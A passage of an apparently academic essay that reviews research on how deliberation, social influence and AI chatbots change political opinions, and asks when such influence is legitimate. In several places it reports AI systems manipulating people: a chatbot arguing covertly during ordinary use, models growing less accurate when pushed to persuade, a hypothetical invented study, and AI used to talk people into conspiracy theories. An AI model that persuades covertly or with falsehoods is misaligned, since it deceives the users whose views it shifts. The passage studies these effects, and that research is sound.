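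But participants didn't change their minds independently. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend, so there were only about 40 separate conversations, and the real margin of error is wider. The calculation also assumes the same briefing, the same experts and the same moment in politics. A different briefing committee might have written less about the national debt, one of the Democrats' other worries.

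The best check would be to repeat the deliberation with new people. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls, according to Hewitt and colleagues, but true repeats are rare because organisers usually want an answer to a new question. Something close to a repeat took place in Texas between 1996 and 1998, when eight electricity companies each held a deliberative poll of their customers on future energy supplies. On average across the eight polls, the share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from about half to over four-fifths. This is encouraging, but the polls used a similar format, and an average can hide differences between them. A 2024 edition of *America in One Room*, followed up in Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, also covered climate change and energy, but its participants were all young,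 so it can't serve as a repeat of the earlier polls.

Even if the average result were perfectly repeatable, the voter might reach a different view each time she deliberated. The organisers assigned people to small groups at random, and Goyal and colleagues found in other deliberations that opinion tended to shift towards whichever side had more support in the group. Averaging over 40 groups smooths out these differences, but the voter sits in only one group. To learn whether her view is stable, researchers would have to send the same people through a second weekend with a different group and compare their views after each, which none of these studies did.

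### Ten months later

The 2019 participants did answer the policy questions again in July 2020, without a second weekend.

| Average score (0 liberal, 10 conservative) | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later | Share of the change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
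| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |

Ten months later, most of the large shifts had mostly disappeared. Health care looks like an exception, but its original shift was small, and opinion can change over that time for reasons unrelated to the weekend. When Fishkin and colleagues compared these changes with the control group's, the long-term effects appeared to disappear.

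They don't think this discredits the weekend, which was meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards memories fade, and people return to their usual friends and news, in this case during a bitter election campaign. That is a fair defence of deliberative polls as a way of advising governments. But anyone who uses them to define a voter's unaided view has to choose between what she thought on the Sunday of the weekend and what she thought the following July. If deliberation shows what she would really think, her July view is the wrong one to use. But the other participants and the experts may have temporarily moved her away from a view that suits her better, and the fact that she changed back doesn't show which explanation is right.

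In October 2020, a year after the weekend of deliberation, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group preferred him by 3.8. Some of that gap existed before anyone deliberated, because the participants who answered in October had started out 0.36 points more liberal than their counterparts in the control group. To adjust for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict each participant's vote from their characteristics and opinions in 2019. Participants with moderate views still supported Biden more than predicted. The researchers propose that this reflects a "civic awakening", in which people who had deliberated followed politics more closely and had more confidence in their own opinions. So a weekend of deliberation may change how someone votes even if it has little lasting effect on her opinions of particular policies.

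### When everyone in the room leans the same way

In Dallas, the organisers chose who deliberated together. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied what happens when people deliberate with others who already lean their way. They had 63 people in Colorado discuss civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and global warming, in groups drawn from either mostly liberal Boulder or mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal on all three subjects and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two sets of groups were further apart than before.

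Psychologists call this *group polarisation*. Fishkin and colleagues summarise two causes that Sunstein and others proposed. People compare themselves with the group and adjust their views to fit in, and they hear a lopsided selection of arguments.

The selection of arguments can matter even if everyone reasons well. Suppose six people in Boulder each know two arguments for a carbon tax that the others haven't heard, and all six know the same argument against it. After a frank discussion, each knows twelve arguments for the tax and one against, and has good reason to be more confident in supporting it. Six people in Colorado Springs who began with mostly arguments against the tax could become more confident in opposing it in the same way.

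A deliberative poll weakens both causes. Random assignment puts people with different views in the same small group, and moderators try to have the group discuss the briefing's arguments on both sides without hinting at their own opinions. More than 90% of the Dallas participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Nobody asks the group for a show of hands or a joint verdict, and participants record their final views in private. Sunstein (2000) accepted that groups in these polls don't systematically polarise, and attributed this to the distinctive setting.

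The Colorado experiment was small and didn't send similar people to both cities, so it can't show what a Boulder resident would have thought after an evening in Colorado Springs. But it makes it likely that she would reach a different view after talking to her neighbours than after a weekend like the one in Dallas. According to Fishkin and colleagues, in the polls that separated the effects of information and discussion, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion therefore seems to matter a great deal.

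Neither conversation is obviously the unaided one. She would actually have talked to her neighbours. The group in Dallas is fairer, but it exists only because somebody arranged it. A chatbot that gives her the best conservative arguments would move her away from the view she would have reached with her neighbours, and possibly towards the one she would have reached in a mixed group.

### How the same people can reach opposite majorities

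Hearing other people's opinions can also change where people end up when the group is evenly split to begin with. Imagine a town of 100 people considering a new proposal to let software represent people in small claims courts. Half have read an article in favour, half have read one against, and nobody knows anything else about it. They give their opinions in public, one at a time. Each person goes with her own article unless one side is ahead by two or more, in which case she goes with that side. This rule is quite sensible, since two other people's opinions may well be better evidence than one article.

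If the first two speakers have both read the favourable article, the third sees a lead of two and agrees, whatever she has read. So does everybody after her, and the town ends up 100 to 0 in favour. The same 100 people, with the same articles and rule, end up 100 to 0 against if two readers of the other article stand at the front. If the first two disagree, the score is level and the next two speakers are in the same position as they were. So someone in the middle of the queue ends up for or against the proposal depending on who happened to stand at the front.

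Real people are less obedient, and two teams have tested how much early choices matter by running the same process several times with separate groups. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what anyone else had done. The rest were each assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

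The researchers ran this experiment twice, first with the songs randomly arranged and then with the most downloaded at the top. Both times, a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between groups of people who chose independently, and the ranked list made the differences larger. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

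People may be easier to sway on unknown songs than on politics. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) therefore used the same design in two experiments with 4,581 Democrats and Republicans. The researchers wrote 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies, and tested them beforehand to keep existing party differences small. In eight of each experiment's ten worlds, participants saw whether Democrats or Republicans had so far been more likely to agree with a statement. In the other two, they answered without this information.

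In the first experiment, the parties didn't differ significantly on any statement in the two worlds without influence. In the eight worlds with influence they often did, but on 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. Between any two of these eight worlds, the party more likely to agree with a statement changed 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. A Democrat who saw her party oppose a proposal that Republicans favoured might have concluded that this followed from what the parties stand for, but she could have concluded the same in another world where the sides were reversed.

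Much depended on the earliest participants. The party difference among the first ten people to answer a statement had a correlation of 0.67 with the difference among everyone who came later. The worlds without influence were a worse guide. (Macy and colleagues give that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.)

### Whether early mistakes correct themselves

Arnout van de Rijt, a sociologist, thinks that results like these exaggerate how long an accidental lead will last. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives a condition for a worse option, A, to stay ahead:

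> P(the next person chooses A) ≥ the share of earlier people who chose A

Suppose only 15% of people would choose A if left to themselves, but 95% of the first batch happen to choose it. If each later batch is the same size and compromises halfway between its own inclination and the overall share so far, 55% of the second batch choose A, which brings the overall share down to 75%. Then 45% of the third batch choose A, and 40% of the fourth. A's lead disappears even though everyone in the later batches follows the crowd to some extent.

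When van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments, including the one on songs, the better options were recovering in all of them. The song experiment had stopped too early for the recovery to finish. In a new experiment with longer sequences, the better option became dominant every time. One of the older studies, by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s, suggests why. People gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line 37% of the time when everyone before them had done so, but only 9% of the time when a single person had answered correctly. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues also found, in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, that social influence needn't make results unpredictable.

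This supports the convergence standard, but less than it appears to. Van de Rijt defines the better option as the one at least half of people would choose independently, so the process returns to what people already preferred. Macy and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people had few existing preferences to return to.

Their participants also saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, which makes a lead much harder to undo. In the first experiment, about 62% of answers in the influenced worlds matched the earlier majority in the participant's own party, compared with 51% in the others. If 62% of people follow their party's majority however small it is, a 62% majority in either direction persists indefinitely, which meets van de Rijt's condition for a lasting lead. Macy and colleagues found no sign that their worlds were converging, though they couldn't rule out eventual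 convergence. They argue that party labels work the same way outside the laboratory, since it's easier to know which party backs a policy than what share of its supporters do.

Their second experiment gives the convergence standard more support. Before giving an opinion, participants had to choose the most plausible explanation for their party's position and then predict, for a chance at $100, which party would be more likely to agree. These tasks weakened the influence of earlier answers. The first ten people's answers now predicted the rest less well (0.42) than answers from the worlds without influence did (0.69). Macy and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks drew attention to the content of the statements. If so, even a little thought about an issue makes people's conclusions depend less on who spoke first. This is only weak evidence, because they hadn't set out to test it and nobody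 in either experiment deliberated with anyone. But it would explain why a briefing and a long weekend of deliberation might give steadier results than a quick look at a party label.

On a new issue, what a person would have thought without the AI may depend on a few accidents, which can include the AI's influence on other people. Suppose that when a community starts discussing software in small claims courts, a chatbot persuades the first ten people to adopt one view, and hundreds of others later adopt it from them. Many of those others have never used the chatbot but would have thought the opposite without it. A company that compared its users with non-users in the same community would find hardly any difference in their views, because the chatbot had influenced both groups.

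### Oxford or Harvard

Old and carefully considered beliefs can depend on accidents too. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote about manipulation) described choosing to do his graduate work at Oxford when he could have gone to Harvard. At Oxford he came to accept that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", while others are true because of how the world is. Most philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, rejected this distinction, and Cohen thought he probably would have too if he had gone there. He didn't believe Oxford was the better place to learn the truth about the matter, and each side knew the other's arguments. It troubled him that he still believed in the distinction.

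Few people would say that Cohen's teachers at Oxford wronged him by giving him their arguments and listening to his. Yet the convergence standard makes their influence illegitimate if the baseline is what he would have believed without Oxford, because he would have held the opposite view. The standard also rules out Harvard's influence on his contemporaries there, for the same reason.

Philosophers have mostly discussed a separate question, whether Cohen should still have held the belief. It matters here because a defender of the standard might say that a view is less properly someone's own if learning where it came from gives her a reason to drop it.

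Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubted that the history of a belief raises a special problem. Much of the trouble in cases like Cohen's comes from disagreement. Clever people at Harvard had considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion, which might be a reason for Cohen to be less sure. That reason would be just as good if he had been born in Oxford and had never thought of going anywhere else. What he would have believed at Harvard adds little. Similarly, if the voter learns that she would have ended at 1 after a weekend with small employers, she should look into why thoughtful people end at 1. She can do that without knowing what she would have concluded after that weekend.

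Another possible reply is that Cohen was lucky. Adam Elga discussed this idea in an unpublished 2008 paper, *Lucky to Be Rational*. Some luck of this kind is harmless. The surveyor was lucky that the chatbot gave him Wantzel's proof, but that is no reason for him to doubt it, because he now has evidence he would otherwise have lacked. Cohen can't say the same, since the two departments had the same evidence. He would have to claim he was lucky to learn the better way of weighing it. That may be true, but his contemporary at Harvard can claim the same just as sincerely, and neither can support this without relying on the training in question.

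In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Katia Vavova proposes that a person should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken, where "independent" means that the reason doesn't rest on the belief in dispute. Suppose the voter discovers that a hypnotist tossed a coin to decide which belief about job losses to give her. She can see, without taking any view on job losses, that this method was no better than guessing, so she should stop trusting the belief. But learning only that an irrelevant factor influenced her is not enough. Vavova rejects the stricter demand that people have independent reason to think they are reliable, because hardly any belief could meet it. For example, people can't show that their moral judgment is reliable without using some of that judgment.

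The implications of Vavova's test for Cohen are less clear. The existence of Harvard doesn't show that Oxford trains people badly, but the departments contradicted each other, so at least one of them was producing philosophers with a false belief. Cohen could see this without taking a side. If he had no independent reason to trust Oxford more, he arguably had reason to be less confident. He might have kept his belief while relying on it much less than he would on a proof.

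### Too strict a test, or weaker beliefs

Most people's religion, politics and tastes would probably have been different if they had grown up elsewhere. If an influence is legitimate only when the person would have reached the same view without it, then most parents, teachers and friends have influenced people illegitimately. It is far more plausible that the test is too strict. Someone who wants to apply it only to AI would still need to explain why a chatbot may not do what an honest tutor may. That explanation would have to rest on something other than the views people end up with, such as the chatbot's reach or the interests of the company behind it.

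The other conclusion is also partly right. People have some reason to hold a view less firmly when it depends heavily on which room they sat in or who spoke first. This applies much more to how the voter weighs a café owner's livelihood against a carer's rent than to how many people in her state earn less than $20 an hour, which she can check. It also applies to her old view as much as to her new one. If she would have ended at 1 after one honest conversation and at 7 after another, her original 3 was probably just as accidental, so a chatbot that moves her away from it hasn't necessarily replaced a more authentic view.

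Cohen could see how much his belief depended on Oxford only because Harvard taught the opposite. If every philosophy department of the time had taught the distinction, his belief would have depended on his education just as much, but he would have had no reason to suspect it. The same could happen if millions of people first heard about each new issue from a few chatbots that framed it in the same way. A researcher who compared one group of users with another would then find that they had all reached the same views.

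## How opinions move over months, with AI and without it

Even if nobody mentions the minimum wage to the voter all winter, her unaided view may no longer be a 3 in spring. Researchers who interview the same people repeatedly have found that opinions rarely stay fixed until something changes them, but they disagree about why.

### Opinions that nobody is trying to change

The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

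If these people had been changing their minds, the changes should have added up, so that answers four years apart resembled each other less than answers two years apart. With a correlation of 0.4 over each two-year gap, steady drift would leave a correlation of about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four years. Converse found that answers on whether government should leave electricity and housing to private business correlated about as strongly over four years as over two. He concluded that a minority held firm views and most of the rest answered more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*.

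In 1975, Christopher Achen objected that vague questions would produce the same pattern. Someone with a firm view may still answer anywhere from 3 to 5 if the question is unclear, and her answers will vary as much over two years as over four.

If Achen is right about the voter, she has a Y(0), and a researcher could estimate it by asking her several questions and averaging the answers. If Converse is right, her 3 was close to random, and she had no view for the chatbot to displace when it moved her to 7. In that case, the convergence standard has nothing to compare her 7 with.

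The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey asked whether adults who change their answers keep the new ones. For *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), they took 183 questions that a long-running American survey had put to the same people three times, two years apart. They tested how well the first two answers predicted the third:

> third answer = a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

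If people update their views and keep the changes, only their latest answer helps predict the next one, so φ is 1. If their answers vary around a settled view, the first two answers are equally informative, so φ is ½. If the voter said 3 and then 5, we would expect a third answer of about 5 in the first case and about 4 in the second.

The settled point fitted most of the questions better. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues. So Y(0) next year is probably close to Y(0) now for a 50-year-old on an obscure question, but it is more likely to change for a 22-year-old on an issue that is always in the news. Only a comparison group surveyed on the same date can show how much it has changed.

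An opinion can also move without any new information. In a 1973 experiment by Orden Sadler and Abraham Tesser, people heard a likeable or an unlikeable partner and then either thought about the partner or did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner came to like the likeable one more and the unlikeable one less. Tesser proposed that people call up thoughts that fit their first reaction and reinterpret the ones that don't. He found similar effects on social issues, and stronger ones when people already had organised ideas about the subject.

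The voter might therefore move from 3 to 2 after thinking about the minimum wage on her own for fifteen minutes. Her unaided view depends partly on whether she has been thinking about the question, and a survey can start her thinking. This is also a problem for the reflection baseline, because time to think is supposed to improve her view, and here it only makes her view more extreme.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

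Kalla's field experiment is the newest evidence on AI's influence over time and the closest to everyday use. Eight weeks of covert argument about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved people about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation. Participants had used the chatbot platform for four weeks before the covert arguing began, so they knew it well. Of the 3,160 people in the experiment, 2,566 (81%) completed the final survey.

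There is no sign that many small pushes added up. Surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect in any week and no upward trend. The people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the covert argument later heard it 2.4 times as often as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but it didn't persuade them any more than it persuaded the others.

However, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added prompts to get people talking about the economy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a discreet chatbot gets few chances to persuade than that repeated long conversations would have little effect. *Talk2AI* (2026) may help show what repeated conversations do. In its dataset, people discussed one topic, such as climate change, with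 the same model over four weeks. But participants were randomly assigned to one of four models, so the data are better suited to comparing models than to showing what people would have thought without one.

Kalla's results are also weak evidence that the covert influence wore off within days. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to influence them in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. It was 0.059 among those who had done so in the seven days before the survey, and 0.034 among everyone. People chose their own topics, so those who gave the chatbot a chance may have differed from the others in other ways.

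A side test gives a cleaner estimate of fading. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favorably or gave a balanced account. The two groups differed by 0.168 standard deviations afterwards and by 0.101 three weeks later, so the *persistence*, or share of the original difference that remained, was about 60%. Both groups had talked to an AI, so the test measures how much of a slant's effect lasts compared with a balanced conversation, which is arguably the comparison a regulator would care about most.

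### What is left after a month, or ten

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of these experiments. AI systems and human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world-champion debaters, argued by text with people in Britain about ten policy proposals. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

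On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems moved people's opinions by 12.9 points and the human persuaders moved them by 7.3. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of the effect that lasted was 14% for the AI and 5% for the humans. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and nearly a third of the 4,055 participants didn't answer it, but people returned at similar rates whether an AI or a human had argued with them.

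In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Averaged across versions, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Fewer than 4% of participants dropped out before giving their final opinion. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

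Some changes in opinion hardly fade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the AI. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false.

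Other studies followed people for shorter periods. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation made people more willing to admit they might be wrong, and that the gain over a control group was the same size after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's effect on moral judgments was slightly larger after two weeks than on the day of the conversation, though only about 50 people took part. In two trials with 811 and 838 Americans, Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot reduced polarisation, with effects that lasted a month.

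It isn't clear why the conspiracy beliefs stayed weaker while opinions on British policy drifted back. One plausible reason is that the AI had answered the particular evidence each person relied on, and few people heard that evidence defended again in the next two months, whereas public arguments about tax and immigration continued. A stubborn belief about the facts may also be easier to settle than an opinion about what the government should do. But the follow-ups came after different intervals, which may explain part of the difference.

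### A thesis on kidney sales

How long a change appears to last also depends on what it is measured against. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) asked 632 Americans to rate their feelings about legal kidney markets from 1 to 9. Some then talked for about four minutes with GPT-3.5, which argued for legalisation by appealing to the general good, individual rights or emotion, or by telling a story. The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view.

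| When Sheen asked | People still taking part | Extra change in the chatbot groups, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 632 | 0.42 | < 0.001 |
| One week later | 499 | 0.26 | 0.014 |
| Seven weeks later | 449 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Eighteen weeks later | 350 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Sheen concludes that the change was still there after eighteen weeks, which is true if the chatbot groups are compared with their own starting point. Among those who stayed in the study, their average had gone from 3.95 to 4.27, a significant rise. But opinions can move for other reasons, and by week seven the difference from the control group was no longer significant. This doesn't show that the effect had vanished, because 45% of participants had left by week eighteen and the study could easily have missed a modest lasting effect.

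In a second study, with GPT-4o and 867 people, the same thing happened sooner. The chatbot groups had clearly moved further than the control group on the day of the chat (0.36 standard deviations) but not a week later (0.13, p = 0.10).

Sheen's control group wrote a paragraph about their opinion, which is close to the solitary thinking that Tesser studied. Their average hardly changed, going from 3.61 to 3.57 over eighteen weeks. This is consistent with Tesser, because if supporters became keener and opponents more hostile, the average could stay the same while the spread of answers grew. The spread did grow slightly, from a standard deviation of 2.44 to 2.65, but chance could easily produce that among 85 people.

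### More persuasive and less accurate

A company that tunes a chatbot to be more persuasive may also make it less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. The models were most persuasive when they made many claims in a conversation, but they also tended to be less accurate when they did this.

- Telling a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to focus on facts and evidence made it more persuasive than other instructions did. The accurate share of its claims was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions.
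- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and the accurate share of its claims was about 12.5 points lower.
- Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies added 2.3 points of persuasion to the open models, and cut accuracy by 2.2 points.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The better explanation is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of good ones. If so, a company might avoid the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy by checking claims before the chatbot makes them. The company would have to choose to do this, because its users won't force it to. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no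 relation (r = 0.05) to whether people felt that the persuader had lied.

### What a lasting change is evidence of

There is some reason to hope that only legitimate changes of opinion last. Sheen draws on the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's theory that opinions last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments than when they have reacted to something superficial, such as an attractive speaker. On that theory, a change that lasts for months is some evidence that the person thought about the arguments.

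But thinking hard doesn't help much when the premise is false. The voter who read the chatbot's invented study may still be at 7 a year later because she spent all evening thinking about it. Researchers have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. If Bob still holds his new beliefs next summer, we can conclude that the conversation persuaded him, but not that it should have.

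People also don't have to remember the reasons for a view to keep it. In Sheen's second study, people who said they had vivid memories of the conversation had changed slightly more a week later (r = 0.12), but how accurately they remembered the arguments was unrelated to how much they changed (r = −0.01). Some had presumably kept the conclusion and forgotten the argument. This is common with good arguments too, since few people who accept that the Earth goes round the Sun could say how anyone found out.

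A change that fades is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the chatbot gives the voter the true number of low earners in her state, she moves to 7, and by summer she has forgotten the figure and is back at 3. She has lost information she would probably have wanted to keep. Alternatively, she may have remembered the figure but decided, after talking to a café owner, that it mattered less than she had thought. A survey in summer would record a 3 in both cases.

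A researcher could partly distinguish forgetting from reconsidering by showing her the transcript again. If she goes back to 7, she had probably forgotten, and if she stays at 3, she has probably reconsidered. The test is imperfect because rereading a persuasive conversation could persuade her again.

The larger problem is that changes in opinion usually seem to fade. We would expect this if Kiley and Vaisey are right that most adults' opinions return to a settled point, and opinions also mostly drifted back after the deliberative weekend in Dallas. The result of applying the convergence standard therefore depends heavily on when opinions are measured, as it did for the voter who had forgotten the invented study by spring. After a month, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a good deal of influence would count as illegitimate under the standard. After ten months, nearly all the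 AI's influence in the British experiments would count as legitimate, whether its claims were true or false.

### Chatbots against search engines

Most of these experiments compare people who talked to an AI about an issue with people who gave it no further attention. But someone with a question and no chatbot would often search for the answer. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares AI conversations with internet searches, so it comes closer than the others to testing whether people would have learned the same things by themselves.

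The study began with a survey of 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users had asked chatbots about politics or current affairs in the run-up, an estimated total of up to 13% of eligible voters.

The main experiment had 1,147 participants in Britain, who rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. The true statements came from reports by think tanks of various political leanings. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and others used an ordinary search engine. Afterwards they rated all the statements again. About 6% of the chatbot group and 7% of the search group dropped out.

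Researching a topic raised people's belief in true statements about it, relative to false ones, by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The chatbot and search groups gained almost equally, with a difference of 0.02. The chatbot group was slightly faster, averaging 17.9 minutes for both topics compared with 19.8 for the search group.

Political opinions moved together too. Whichever tool people used, research made them agree somewhat more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, and again the difference between the tools was 0.02. Someone who noticed only that chatbot users had shifted to the left might suspect the chatbots of bias. The search group shows that people who looked things up for themselves shifted the same way. (The search results, or the choice of topics and statements, might of course lean to the left as well.)

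These results show that whether the same conversations meet a convergence standard depends on what "unaided" means. The chatbots changed people's beliefs compared with the two topics each person left alone, so they fail if "unaided" means doing nothing. If it means spending the same time with a search engine, they pass, at least on average.

The second comparison seems fairer to a useful chatbot, but it doesn't quite show what people would have done unaided either. The researchers told the search group what to research and paid them to do it. Otherwise, many of them would have looked up something unrelated, such as football.

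Luettgau and colleagues are also a little too confident that the tools were equivalent. They decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible. The plausible range for the true difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13. They take this range as support for equivalence because it covers the whole negligible band, but the usual rule requires the range to fit inside the band. The data can't rule out a difference half as large as the benefit of doing research at all. It is safer to conclude that any advantage for either tool was probably modest.

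A second experiment, with 1,711 people, is harder to interpret. The researchers told GPT-4o either to agree with the user or to argue persuasively for a side picked at random, and neither instruction changed the average result. But a chatbot that argues for a random side will sometimes move people towards the truth and sometimes away from it, so the average effect could be near zero even if the chatbot persuaded people in both cases. The 2025 persuasion experiments, which measured movement towards the side the AI was arguing for, found large effects.

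Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, reached similar conclusions in two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. They assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantially from Google users in either respect. ChatGPT did improve their comprehension of what they had researched.

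Both teams compared people who used a chatbot with people who searched without one. That comparison is getting harder to make because search engines now put AI summaries above their results and chatbots search the web. Luettgau and colleagues note that their search condition may already be closer to how people used to look things up than to how they do now.

### Whether the others catch up

Researchers should be able to test whether a chatbot only brings people sooner to a view they would have reached anyway. They would randomly assign some people to use the chatbot and others not to, then survey both groups again over the following months. If the chatbot only sped up the change, its users would keep the views they held after the conversation, and the comparison group would gradually come to share them.

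An invented example shows why tracking only the gap between the groups isn't enough. Each row gives average support for a $20 minimum wage on the evening of the conversation, then three and six months later.

| What happens | Chatbot group | Comparison group | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others catch up | 7 → 7 → 7 | 3 → 5 → 7 | 0 |
| The influence fades | 7 → 5 → 3 | 3 → 3 → 3 | 0 |
| They meet in the middle | 7 → 6 → 5 | 3 → 4 → 5 | 0 |
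| The influence lasts | 7 → 7 → 7 | 3 → 3 → 3 | 4 |

The gap between the groups closes in the first three rows, so a researcher who reported only the gap would conclude in all three cases that the effect had decayed to nothing. But only in the first row did the chatbot lead people to a view sooner than they would have reached it without the chatbot. Researchers need each group's average at each date to tell the rows apart.

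None of the AI experiments described above was designed to test for this pattern, though several included part of what such a test needs. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with people's own research but didn't survey anyone later. Kalla surveyed people week after week, but the covert effect was too small to show whether a comparison group was catching up. Sheen's averages look like fading, because the control group stayed at about 3.6 while the chatbot groups slipped part of the way back. Convergence would require the control group to move toward the chatbot groups, but few people hear much about kidney markets in an ordinary eighteen weeks, so the control group had little opportunity to catch up.

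The 2026 British experiments are the most promising place to look, because their effects were large and the follow-up came up to ten months later. The gap with the comparison group fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and some of that fall could have come from the comparison group moving toward the proposals. It probably didn't move much, since it would have had to warm to ten different proposals, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue for them most persuasively. But Hackenburg and colleagues have published the data behind their results, so somebody could check.

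People without AI are most likely to catch up with those who use it when they will soon get the missing information anyway. In a 1993 article, Andrew Gelman and Gary King tried to explain why polls vary so much during American presidential campaigns when political scientists can predict the results quite well months ahead. They argued that voters learn during the campaign which candidate suits their existing interests and values, and end up roughly where one would have expected. If they are right, voters who got the same information from a chatbot in June should be closer to their final choice than other voters over the summer, but the others should catch up by November. An experiment could test this by surveying both groups every month until the election.

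The study's designers would have to allow for the noise that Converse found. Suppose they recruit only people who put themselves at 3 or below. Some of those people were feeling more hostile than usual that day and will give a higher answer next time whatever happens. The comparison group's average will then rise over the following months, as if its members were learning what the chatbot group already knows. Using one survey to recruit people and a second to measure their starting point would remove most of this effect.

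Even if the comparison group really did catch up, that wouldn't show that the chatbot had been honest, because the invented study and the true figures can both move people to 7. It also wouldn't show that the comparison group got there unaided, because its members might have heard the argument from friends in the chatbot group or asked other chatbots. The researchers would need to ask what people had read and whom they had talked to, and find enough volunteers willing to go without AI until November.

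## What people conclude when AI argues both sides or mediates a discussion

A chatbot that argues for one side has no incentive to mention its own mistakes. Suppose the voter instead watches two AI systems argue about the $20 minimum wage, one for it and one against, and each earns a reward for convincing her. If the supporter cites an invented study, the opponent can gain by telling her that it doesn't exist. The supporter can likewise gain by bringing up home carers when the opponent talks only about struggling cafés. She would hear many of the objections she might have found by looking into the question properly, which could bring her closer to her own considered view.

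### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debates like this in *AI safety via debate* to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two systems each give an answer, which may be the same, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where the judge should go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until neither expects to change the judge's mind with another statement. The judge has followed only one line of argument, but if both debaters are good, she can infer something about the arguments they left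 out, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

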